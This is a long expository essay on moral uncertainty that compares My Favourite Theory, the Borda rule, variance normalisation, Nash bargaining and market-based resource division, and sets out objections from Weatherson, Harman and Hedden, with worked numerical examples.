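The main dispute is about when two views count as one theory, a problem for My Favourite Theory that Ord noticed first. Gustafsson and Torpman answered that they do only if the person is sure they will never disagree about what she should do. MacAskill tests this answer with the case of Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She gives 2 per cent credence to utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98 per cent to prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more if its recipient is worse off. Because she is unsure how much more it matters, she splits the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, which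 count as separate theories on Gustafsson and Torpman's answer. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and My Favourite Theory requires her to act on it although she is 98 per cent sure that this is wrong.

In an unpublished reply, Gustafsson argued that the objection depends on the principle that a conscientious person never does what is almost certainly wrong when she could do what is almost certainly right. Someone who follows this principle through a series of choices can end up with a worse sequence than she could have had. MacAskill and colleagues deny that they rely on it, since it conflicts with maximising expected choiceworthiness. It does conflict, but Tracy's case assumes that nobody can compare the stakes, and without that comparison almost the only reason to choose the equal distribution is that it is very probably right. Their own Borda rule also selects whichever of two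 options is more likely to be better. They concede that their account can lead a person in circles from one choice to the next, but argue that this is acceptable.

The concession may explain why the corresponding chapter of the book omits an argument from MacAskill's thesis. In the thesis, he objected that My Favourite Option produces cycles, and showed that planning ahead does not protect a person from a trader who repeats each refused offer up to three times.

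Gustafsson also suggested grouping theories whose stakes can be compared, then maximising expected choiceworthiness within the group that has the most credence. This helps Tracy if the versions of prioritarianism share a scale. If none of her theories can be compared, each forms its own group, and she again follows a theory she is almost certain is false. The case against My Favourite Theory seems stronger than the case for the Borda rule, because Tracy should also choose the equal distribution under several other rules.

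### The case for expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Ord observed that many writers treated maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default view, but few had argued for it directly. The book's direct argument is that people should handle moral and factual doubt in the same way. Suppose Sophie is certain that she must not eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but is unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a great deal of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to order chicken, which the authors find bizarre.

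MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that it makes sense to speak of the chances that a moral claim is true, even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They point out that the same is true in mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is 7.

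They also answer the complaint that their rule demands too much, which Barry and Tomlin had made using the example of Sue and her $30,000. If Peter Singer is wrong and Sue has no duty to give, she still has a reason to spend the money on herself, so giving it away would be a slight mistake. This is close to Lockhart's reply, but it requires only ordinary self-interest, not a belief in moral duties to oneself.

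The answer then depends on the size of the stakes. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, a donation of about $3,200 could do roughly as much good as saving a young child's life. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that amount, and the authors think it would still be wrong if spending it gave the child only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. At one in a hundred, they are no longer sure. They infer that keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as bad. Someone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's view should therefore give, and someone with a credence below 0.01 may perhaps keep the money.

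They call this calculation very rough, and it leaves a wide gap between the two thresholds. But it shows that the rule doesn't automatically imply anything about charity. A person still has to decide how plausible Singer's argument is, which requires ordinary moral philosophy.

### What the thesis and the book owe to earlier writers

MacAskill acknowledged earlier work on the question. On the second page of his introduction he names Lockhart, Ross and Sepielli among the philosophers who had argued that moral uncertainty should affect how people act, and he later describes all three as defenders of that view. Both the thesis and the book credit Lockhart with suggesting My Favourite Option and note that he ultimately rejected it. The book takes its classification of theories of supererogation from Sepielli's dissertation, which it also cites for an argument that people should treat moral and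 factual doubt alike.

MacAskill also disagrees with Ross, arguing that the best choice may be a compromise that no theory recommends, like the driver's call to the animal rescue service. His example is a doctor who can cure a man, cure two chimpanzees, or divide the drug so that the man recovers almost completely and the animals partly. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees matter morally and that they don't. Dividing the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but it is the sensible choice.

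In the thesis, MacAskill also mistakenly called James Hudson's 1989 paper the first modern article on moral uncertainty. The book instead names Lockhart's 1977 article in *Mind*, followed by two papers on abortion from 1977 and 1985, and credits Tarsney, another specialist, with pointing them out. MacAskill had therefore written a doctorate on moral uncertainty without finding the earliest modern article on it, even though it had appeared in a leading journal. Critics find the same kind of oversight in alignment writers.

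The book's acknowledgements include Ross, Sepielli, Gustafsson, Bostrom and Cotton-Barratt, but not Lockhart. They single out Tarsney for especially detailed comments. He had thanked MacAskill, Ord, Bykvist and Sepielli in his University of Maryland dissertation, and he later worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He was therefore a friendly critic, but he still attacked one of the book's main proposals in a leading journal. Gustafsson and Torpman disagreed more deeply, also in print.

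In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says that many or even most philosophers deny that what a person ought to do depends on her moral uncertainty.

### Money, institutions and time

MacAskill thanks academic funders for supporting his graduate work, including Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Fulbright Commission, the Society for Applied Philosophy and two Oxford colleges, but names no organisation concerned with AI. The moral parliament had more direct ties to AI safety through the Future of Humanity Institute, although Newberry and Ord acknowledge a grant from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme.

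In 2020, the year the book came out, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute, which belonged to it, from hiring and raising funds. The institute closed in April 2024. The book is still available because Oxford University Press released it under a licence that lets anyone download it free. Stockholm University, Bykvist's employer, also offers a copy.

Academic publication was slow. In September 2019 Wei Dai reported in Ngo's forum thread that Ord had told him the forthcoming book "doesn't really include any post-2014 thinking at all". This is a second-hand account of an informal remark, but the texts largely support it. The judge, the manager and the commander appear in both the 2014 thesis and the 2020 book, with the same starting credences and nearly the same wording. Only the commander's credences after she hears the new arguments differ. The later material in these chapters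 is mainly replies to critics and corrections, such as the one about Lockhart's article.

MacAskill's voting rule appeared in *Mind* about two years after his thesis, and in the book four years after that. Bostrom's post on the parliament received comments from readers but was not refereed. MacAskill's referees found a serious flaw in his rule, and he had an answer to it before he published. But readers had to wait for the academics' current views, and the 2020 book still didn't include the question Dai had posted in 2014 about how much to care about the universe's unused resources.

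## Normalising by variance and bargaining between theories

The Borda rule uses only the order in which each theory ranks a person's options. Many theories also imply how much better one option is than another, but each uses its own scale. Two proposals use this extra information without assuming a common scale. In the first, a person rescales the theories so that each one's scores have the same variance, then chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. In the second, she imagines the theories bargaining, as in the moral parliament, but finds the outcome with a formula from economics instead of a vote.

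Suppose a town planner must choose a use for a plot of land. She has credence 0.6 in theory 1, on which only people matter, and 0.4 in theory 2, on which only wild animals matter.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Raw weighted sum | Theory 1 normalised | Theory 2 normalised | Normalised weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: playground | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1.14 | −1.39 | 0.13 |
| B: closed nature reserve | 0 | 100 | 40 | −1.30 | 0.93 | −0.41 |
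| C: park with a pond | 6 | 80 | 35.6 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Using the raw figures, she chooses the reserve, but only because theory 2 has larger numbers. Dividing those numbers by 10 would put the park first without changing the theory.

She normalises a theory by subtracting the mean of its figures from each figure and dividing the result by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Theory 1 has a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 4.11, so the playground scores (10 − 5.33) / 4.11 = 1.14. Theory 2 has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 43.2. Both theories now have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the park ranks first whatever scales they started on.

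### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend variance normalisation by appealing to "equal say", the principle that two theories in which you have equal credence should have equal influence over your decisions. An example from Brian Hedden, quoted in the book by MacAskill and colleagues, shows how badly an arbitrary scale can violate this principle. Suppose you treat one unit of average happiness as equal to one unit of total happiness, and a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. You would then have to adopt the policy unless you were more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that the average is what matters. If you instead matched the two theories at some enormous population, average utilitarianism would determine almost every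 real decision.

Sepielli had objected that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say bears on how they really compare. But if there is no fact about how two theories compare, a person still has to put them on a common scale, and they think she should choose one that favours neither.

Lockhart's equity principle equalises the range of each theory's scores. Sepielli and Sen had each mentioned alternatives. Sepielli's was to equalise the gap between the best option and the average. Suppose one theory scores four options 0, 10, 10 and 10, and its mirror image scores them 10, 0, 0 and 0. The gap is 2.5 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so equalising the gaps gives the first theory three times the weight of the second. Sen's alternative, which in effect uses the gap between the average and the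 worst option, has the opposite bias. Equalising either the range or the variance gives a theory and its mirror image the same weight.

Normalising by range has a different fault. Suppose Sophie has credence 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the first as creating ten billion lives of agony is on the second. She must then tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolute ban were far smaller.

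Normalising by variance reduces this effect because variance depends on all the options, not only the two extremes. Suppose the absolutist theory permits half of all options and forbids the rest, while on utilitarianism one option in 500 is extreme and the others are near the middle. With equal ranges, the absolutist theory has a standard deviation about 22 times as large. Equalising the variances therefore multiplies the utilitarian figures by about 22 relative to the absolutist ones.

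That may still not be enough for Sophie. If lying would save four people, she should lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory is below about 200 lives. The standard deviation would reach that figure if one option in 2,500 trillion had ten billion lives at stake. The example shows that variance is better than range, but not that it gives Sophie the right answer.

### Two formal arguments

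To avoid relying on examples alone, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also tried to define a theory's "say" mathematically. One definition starts from a flat theory, which rates all options as equally good. Because a flat theory can never affect a decision, they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest flat theory.

With three options, each theory is a point in three-dimensional space. The flat theory nearest to theory 1 gives every option 5.33, and the straight-line distance between them is about 7.1. The distance from theory 2 to its nearest flat theory is about 74.8. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising the distances also equalises the variances.

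The result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equalising the range. If it means the sum of the differences, it supports equalising the average distance from the median. The paper credits an anonymous referee with this point and accepts that the argument does not establish variance by itself. The book, published later the same year, gives the argument without the alternatives and describes variance as the unique way to secure equal say in this sense, which is a stronger and less accurate claim than the paper's.

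The other definition comes from the study of voting power, meaning the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose a person knows nothing about how she will divide her credence, and then adds a tiny amount of credence to one theory. The chance that this switches her choice from option B to option A is proportional to the gap between them on that theory, and so is the benefit that theory assigns to the switch. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives twice the variance.

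This argument also has a variant, in which only the chance of being decisive matters, not the benefit. That variant supports equalising the average gap between options instead. The authors find it more natural to include the benefit, since a utilitarian cares more about getting her way over a million deaths than over a pinprick. Normalising by variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, which is a reason to prefer it but not a proof.

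### The forum version and the problem of counting options

MacAskill had recommended this rule on LessWrong years before the article appeared. When a reader asked him about Bostrom and Ord's parliament, he answered that it was more a suggestion than a concrete proposal. He said that people who can't compare two theories should equalise the theories' variances and then maximise expected value, and that Cotton-Barratt had convinced him.

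Another early collaborator, who described the project in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, posted on LessWrong by July 2018, was much less satisfied with variance. The post compares five rules and finds none that is better in every way. It calls equalising the range the "dumbest" of them but finds that it has the best formal properties.

One of those properties is that copies of an option make no difference. Suppose the planner can choose among five colours for the playground and five for the park gates, but the reserve has only one version. If each version counts as an option, she has eleven. Theory 1 now has a standard deviation of 2.99 and theory 2 one of 41.9. The playground scores 0.11 and the park 0.07, so the added colour choices lead her to build the playground. They don't change the range of either theory.

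MacAskill and colleagues answer this objection in the book by giving each option a size, as they do to repair the Borda rule. If the three uses of the land each have a size of one third, the five playgrounds share a third between them and the park wins again. The journal article bases the sizes on a person's "fundamental prior", roughly the degrees of belief she would have before seeing any evidence. If it used her current beliefs, the scale would change whenever she learned something. The proposal is coherent, but nobody could work out these sizes for a real decision.

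The LessWrong post also objects that irrelevant details can affect the variance. Suppose a council will face one of two equally likely decisions and plans for both in advance. One is about housing and matters only on theory 1, and the other is about wetlands and matters only on theory 2. If the wetlands proposal might arrive in blue or black ink, a complete plan has to cover each case, and the variance of theory 2 across all complete plans is halved. Normalising then makes theory 2's figures about 1.4 times as large. The published rule seems to avoid this problem, since it averages the variance over the decisions a person might face, and splitting one decision into two identical ones does not change the average.

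An option that nobody would choose can also affect the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah gives out charitable grants and splits his credence between two forms of utilitarianism. Suppose he splits it equally.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
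| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Adding the migraine application changes Abdullah's choice from the disease project to the cash project, which narrowly wins. The application makes the first theory's variance so large that the differences among the other three applications shrink. But the cash project is better than the migraine research on both theories, so the research should not affect his choice. Abdullah can avoid the problem by leaving out of the variance calculation any option that another option beats on one theory and at least matches on the other.

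The article and the book differ on the more basic question of when to set the scale, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both. The article recommends a broad version of the rule, which fixes the scale once for all the decisions a person might face. The book tentatively prefers a narrow version, which sets it afresh for each decision. The narrow version is much easier to use, but it produces the same cycles as the parliament and, when there are only two options, ignores the stakes entirely, as Lockhart's principle does.

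According to Oxford's research archive, the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted the peer-reviewed article in August 2019 and published it in February 2020. The article cites earlier defenders of expected choiceworthiness, including Lockhart, Ross and Sepielli, and sceptics such as Hudson and Gracely. It also discusses the parallel problem in economics of comparing how strongly different people want things.

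### Bargaining over the same plot

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for people who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. His solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains, where each person's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what they would get if talks failed.

In the 2014 LessWrong thread on the parliament, Cotton-Barratt tried Nash's bargaining solution on a small example. Two theories had credences of two thirds and one third. Under each theory, one of two decisions mattered twice as much as the other, but the theories differed on which. On the decision that mattered more under the less probable theory, any rule that normalised the two theories in the same way gave a tie. Nash's solution favoured the less probable theory, so bargaining was not equivalent to normalisation.

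Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed the idea into a full paper. They credit Cotton-Barratt with the original suggestion, while Greaves led most of the investigation and the writing. To take account of credence, they raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it:

N(X) = [CW₁(X) − d₁]^C(T₁) × [CW₂(X) − d₂]^C(T₂)

d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point on the two theories. Suppose both are 0 for the plot of land. The playground scores 10^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0, and the reserve also scores 0. The park scores 6^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about 16.9, so it wins. Multiplying theory 2's figures by 1,000 would multiply every product by the same amount and leave the order unchanged, so the planner never has to compare the theories. Dividing a theory into identical copies has no effect either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

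Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between options. At the planner's current credences, no lottery is better than the park. But if her credence in theory 1 rose to 0.8, the best choice would be to toss a coin between the playground and the park. Under variance normalisation, she would build the playground.

### The disagreement point

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Moral theories don't really bargain, so a person has to choose a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds:

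- the worst available result on each theory, which is (0, 0) for the plot of land
- the expected result of a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the decision equals the credence in it
- something outside the calculation, such as doing nothing

They find none of these uniquely compelling, and the choice among them matters. For the planner, the lottery has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 on theory 1 and 0.4 × 100 = 40 on theory 2. The park is also worth 6 on theory 1, so theory 1 gains nothing if the park replaces the lottery. The solution is now a different lottery, with a 30 per cent chance of the playground and a 70 per cent chance of the park.

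The disagreement point also determines how well the method resists fanaticism. Suppose a donor who is 99 per cent sure that insects cannot suffer must choose between helping people and helping insects.

| | Insects cannot suffer (0.99) | Insects can suffer (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Help people | 1 | 0 |
| Help insects | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreement point | −1,000 | −0.1 |

Helping insects has the larger product. Either option is far better for the more probable theory than a failure to agree, so that theory has almost no bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that their method resists fanaticism somewhat better than maximising expected choiceworthiness does, but is not immune. They leave open whether fanaticism is a fault.

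### Attitude to risk and the size of a decision

Maximising the product of the gains is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of their logarithms. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain increases, so the method favours options that do fairly well on every theory.

The bargaining method seems attractive in the case of James, who is unsure whether to give to a charity for the poor or one for animals. Suppose he has credence 0.7 in a theory that favours the first and 0.3 in one that favours the second, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he gives everything to one charity unless the two are tied. Under the bargaining method, if the disagreement point is the worst result on each theory, he gives 70 per cent to the poor and 30 per cent to animals, as many donors would want to.

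But he could equally well draw lots and give the whole sum to one charity, with a 70 per cent chance that it goes to the poor. The draw and the split have the same expected value under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the draw. They count this against the method, which protects James from backing the wrong theory but doesn't make him avoid an option that is a gamble under every theory.

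They also object that the answer depends on how many decisions the person considers together. For example, Jenny must kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She has credence 0.5 in each of two theories.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 | 0 |
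| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with a disagreement point of −10 on each theory, she lets two people die and gives the money to prevent extinction. If she treats it as two decisions, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value on each theory is 0 instead of 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and the parliament has the same defect.

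They say that maximising expected choiceworthiness has no direct equivalent of this problem when the theories treat the two issues as separate. That is true only if the scale stays fixed between decisions. Under the book's narrow version of variance normalisation, Jenny also faces two ties when she decides the issues separately, but gets a clear answer when she decides them together. The article's broad version avoids this.

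Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They think the best argument for bargaining would appeal to worries about fanaticism. Their paper is hard to dismiss as advocacy for an idea from their own circle because they develop a new method in detail and then advise against it, which philosophers rarely do.

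The draft dates from August 2019. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued the paper as a working paper in 2023, when it was already forthcoming in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. The draft says that, as far as the authors knew, nobody had yet explored applying bargaining theory to moral uncertainty. That is fair if it refers to academic work, but the draft cites neither the 2014 LessWrong thread nor Bostrom's post on the parliament.

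### Dividing resources by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start with a hypothetical donor, Jane, who is unsure whether morality requires her to fund deworming pills for distant children or soup kitchens near home. Their intuition is that she should divide her money in proportion to her credence in each moral theory. They point out that Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, distributed very large sums in something like this way, although no existing account of moral uncertainty supported it.

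But simple division can be wasteful. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out and the result has a value of 0 under each theory. If she gives it all to a malaria charity, the result has a value of 3 under each theory.

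Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant therefore model the theories as traders in a market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives spend their shares as they like, but can make a deal if each side gains from it. Jane's two representatives agree to fund the malaria charity. In the case of the pills and the soup kitchens, they have nothing to trade, so Jane splits the money.

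Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as exponents in Nash's formula. Kaczmarek and his co-authors use the same formula but weight all the gains equally, and let credence determine what each representative owns at the start. For divisible resources, their disagreement point is the proportional split, which was not among the candidates in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper.

Their account is also less demanding than many others. Of Sue's $30,000, the representative of Singer's view owns 1 per cent, or $300, and gives it to charity. The other representative lets Sue do as she likes with the remaining $29,700.

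Some choices have nothing to divide. In these cases, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead of money, with a chance of winning equal to your credence in their theory. The representatives can still make deals before the draw. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two people unless you push George in front of it, and you have credence 0.1 in a theory that requires you to push him. Neither representative can offer the other anything, so you would have a 10 per cent chance of having to kill George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

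They offer a second version in which you take whichever action has the highest probability after any deals, so you leave George alone. This removes the randomness that troubled Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. But in a single choice between two options, it has the same main fault as My Favourite Theory, so the diner eats meat again.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem of small worlds by limiting the size of a decision to what a person can settle at the time. Jenny can easily settle both of her questions together, so she should treat them as one decision, but nobody can settle a lifetime of choices at once. This limit is principled, but it doesn't help Jenny if the second choice comes up years later, because she can't plan for a decision she doesn't know she will face.

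## The dispute over whether moral uncertainty should affect action

Lockhart, Ross, Sepielli and the Oxford philosophers all assumed that a person's moral doubts should affect her decisions, but disagreed about how. Sepielli (2016) points out in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that the Catholic theologians had assumed this too. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the assumption. In their view, what you should do depends on which moral theory is true and on what you believe about the facts, and your opinion about which theory is true makes no difference.

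### Weatherson on caring about rightness

Weatherson's 2002 review of Lockhart describes Jane, on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital. A fellow passenger on the subway convinces her that morality requires equal concern for everyone, so she should visit whichever patient most needs company. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. Even if the passenger was wrong, Jane has broken Lockhart's rule, because she did what she thought was probably impermissible. But Weatherson could find nothing to criticise in that case, because she did the right thing and did it out of care for her friend.

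Lockhart had compared people like Jane to a gambler who stakes his life savings on a long shot and wins. Weatherson answered that the gambler wants to back the winner, whichever it is, but Jane need not want to do the right thing, whatever it is. He thought she would be a worse person if that desire, which the philosopher Michael Smith had called a moral fetish, motivated many of her actions. Lockhart can agree that Jane did the right thing, since the gambler also picked the winner, so the example of Jane depends on Weatherson's claim about motives.

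Jane was convinced, but Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, considered people who are in doubt. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for a bottle that probably contains sweetener but may contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about meat and is almost sure that eating steak is permissible, and Weatherson stipulates that she is right. He thinks it would be wrong for Carla to use the bottle, even if it turned out to be harmless, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak.

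Under the simplest principle against moral risk, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Weatherson shows that this principle makes moral doubt incoherent. Suppose Martha is almost sure that eating steak is permissible and has no doubts about tofu. If she accepts the principle and knows what she doubts, she can deduce that eating steak is wrong for her, so she can't remain almost sure that it is permissible. Lockhart avoids the problem by calling the risky choice irrational instead of wrong. Other repairs are possible, so Weatherson looked for an objection that would apply to them all.

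Weatherson compares moral uncertainty to uncertainty about a person's own good. Bob is deciding whether to stop at an art gallery on his way home. He is confident that the visit would do him no more good than the alternatives, but he gives a little credence to a theory on which appreciating art is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks this gives Bob no reason to go. If Bob went because of that theory, he would be pursuing well-being as such rather than any of the things that make up a good life. Likewise, Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, so only a concern for morality as such could make her give up the steak.

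Sepielli starts his reply with a simple version of the argument:

1. Anyone who acts on a rule for moral uncertainty must be motivated by morality as such.
2. Morality as such is a bad motive.
3. If everyone who acts on a rule must have a bad motive, the rule is false.
4. So all rules for moral uncertainty are false.

Weatherson instead argues from the comparison with Bob. Sepielli thinks the comparison works only if something like premise 3 is true, and he denies all three premises.

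Sepielli argues against premise 1 that if Martha has some credence that the cow's suffering matters, the suffering itself can move her, though less strongly than if she were certain, just as someone may drive to a shop that she thinks might be open. Smith himself holds that the force of a moral judgement depends partly on how confident the person is, and he does not think uncertain judgements involve more fetishism than confident ones.

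Sepielli objects to premise 2 by pointing out that Smith was criticising people whose only ultimate motive is rightness. A person could act directly on her concern for friends and animals when she is confident about what matters, and aim at rightness only when she is unsure. If she refused to aim at rightness even then, she would have to act without guidance, which seems no more admirable.

His answer to premise 3 is the most damaging. A bad motive may reduce the credit a person deserves, but it does not change what she should do. Nobody would advise her against an otherwise good act just because her motive was bad. So even if moral hedging always involved a bad motive, a rule that recommended it could still be correct.

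Sepielli accepts Weatherson's narrower conclusion that "this might be wrong" is not enough to show that Martha should avoid the steak, because she also needs to know how wrong eating it might be and what can be said in favour of it. This counts against Lockhart's first rule but not against maximising expected choiceworthiness.

### Harman on blame

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, begins with Anne, who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure. It is poison. Anne is not to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. Harman infers a general principle, that a person is to blame for an act only if she should not have done it given her beliefs. She then argues as follows:

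1. If what people should do depends on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view is not to blame for acting on it.
2. People who act on such views are often to blame.
3. So what people should do does not depend on their moral beliefs in this way.

Premise 2 is the controversial one. Harman supports it with the example of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Harman considers Max clearly blameworthy even if his thinking was not careless. Ethics is hard, and he may have thought about it as much as most people do, listened to the objections and concluded that his critics had fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Unlike Anne, who did not know that she was poisoning anyone, Max knows that he is killing innocent people.

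Another of Harman's examples concerns a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he should keep the promise, but after listening to a conservative speaker he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Suppose that breaking the promise has a badness of 1 if the speaker is wrong, and teaching her has a badness of 20 if the speaker is right. The expected badness is 0.9 for refusing and 2 for teaching her, so he should refuse if he maximises expected choiceworthiness. Harman thinks he should obviously teach her, and that his daughter could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his reason.

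Defenders of moral caution can point to a slaveholder who is 90 per cent sure that he must beat the people he enslaves when they disobey, and 10 per cent sure that doing so is deeply wrong. He should clearly stop. Harman agrees, but says the reason is that beating captive people is wrong and he knows he is doing it, not that he is 10 per cent sure it is wrong. In the father's case the cautious choice is the wrong one, so the two examples suggest that caution looks attractive mainly when it happens to lead to the right act.

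Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, denies premise 1. In his version of uncertaintism, what a person should do depends on how likely the moral claims are, not on how likely she thinks they are. Someone who says "there is a one in ten chance that this is wrong" expresses a degree of belief, and she can be mistaken about the chance. Sepielli puts the probability that morality assigns women a "proper role" at about zero. The father should therefore teach his daughter to drive, and his credence does not excuse a refusal.

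This rule gives the right verdict on the father but doesn't help him much, because he can apply it only with the chances as he sees them, and so he will still refuse. Sepielli also suggests that a person's moral beliefs may excuse him when those beliefs match the real probabilities. Harman rejects this as well, arguing that a killer could be to blame even if he had good reason to trust the people who taught him his morality.

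Harman anticipated the reply that "should" has several senses, one of which depends only on a person's moral beliefs, but she thinks that sense is uninteresting. In her example, Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is not. We can ask what Nora should believe if she considers only Tom's opinion, but the answer tells us nothing important. Sepielli responds that the moral case is different because an uncertain person needs to know what would count as her best attempt at doing right. Telling her to follow the true theory does not help if she does not know which one it is.

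The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related answer, citing the 2020 book by MacAskill and colleagues. Someone who does what she believes to be right may be acting conscientiously, or responding rationally to her beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. If the "should" in a theory of moral uncertainty is about rationality, premise 1 fails, because a person can be both rational and to blame, as Max may be. This seems the best reply to Harman, but it limits what the theory can claim. Her argument still counts against the view that a morally uncertain person can't be morally criticized if she follows the right decision rule.

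### Hedden on finding a rule for every theory

Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, asks whether a satisfactory theory of moral uncertainty is possible, and whether anyone needs one. "MITE" is short for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", his name for maximising expected choiceworthiness. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A satisfactory theory must be able to weigh every moral view that a person could reasonably take seriously.
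2. To weigh them all, it must represent them in a single framework, and no framework can represent them all.
3. Ethics has no clear need for an "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty.
4. So philosophers should probably do without one.

Some of his support for premise 2 comes from the lack of a common scale, which Hudson and Gracely had raised as a problem. Ross had suggested fixing the scale by asking what it would be rational to choose. For example, saying that a hundred times as much is at stake in a veal cutlet on Singer's theory as on a traditional one means, in part, that a person torn between the two should avoid the veal if her credence in Singer's theory is above 0.01. Stefan Riedener, then a doctoral student at Oxford, proved that if judgements like these satisfy certain axioms, a common scale always exists. Hedden accepts the proof but doubts its usefulness, because the rule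 was supposed to tell people what to choose when they are torn, and this approach requires them to know many of the answers already.

His other main example is a theory on which giving $1,000 to charity is admirable but optional. If a person can either give the money online or keep it, she may do either, and the same is true if she can either send it by post or keep it. But if she gives, she should give online, because the money arrives sooner at no extra cost. No set of scores can represent this, because if keeping the money scores the same as each way of giving it, the two ways of giving must also score the same.

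Treating optional acts as ties has another awkward result. Suppose a person is almost certain of this theory but has a tiny credence in a mild egoism that slightly favours keeping the money. Giving and keeping tie on the first theory, so her credence in egoism breaks the tie and she must keep the money.

MacAskill and colleagues deny premise 2, since they use different rules for theories that supply different kinds of information. Their Borda rule needs only rankings, but it does not solve the charity example by itself. On Hedden's description, giving online beats one option and loses to none, so it scores 1, while keeping the money scores 0 and posting it scores −1. Someone certain of the theory would then have to give, although giving is optional under the theory. Theories with optional acts therefore need separate treatment, which Horton and Ross's 2025 account is meant to provide. Another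 possible approach is to ask how much the uncertain person would want each option if a given theory were true, so that all the numbers come from one person's desires rather than from the theories. Premise 2 is in more doubt than it was in 2016, but nobody has yet produced a framework that clearly covers every theory.

To defend premise 3, Hedden considers why philosophers want an "ought" that depends on uncertainty about facts. People often cannot find out the relevant facts but still need guidance, and it seems unfair to blame them for innocent mistakes. He doubts that these reasons apply to moral uncertainty. If people can discover moral truths by reasoning alone, everyone can in principle know them. An uncertain person may have good reason to think further, but the true moral theory can supply that reason, because thinking tends to improve her beliefs. He also argues that ignorance can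 excuse an act without making it what the person ought to have done. A brutal childhood may partly excuse a man who attacks someone, but there is no sense in which he ought to have done it.

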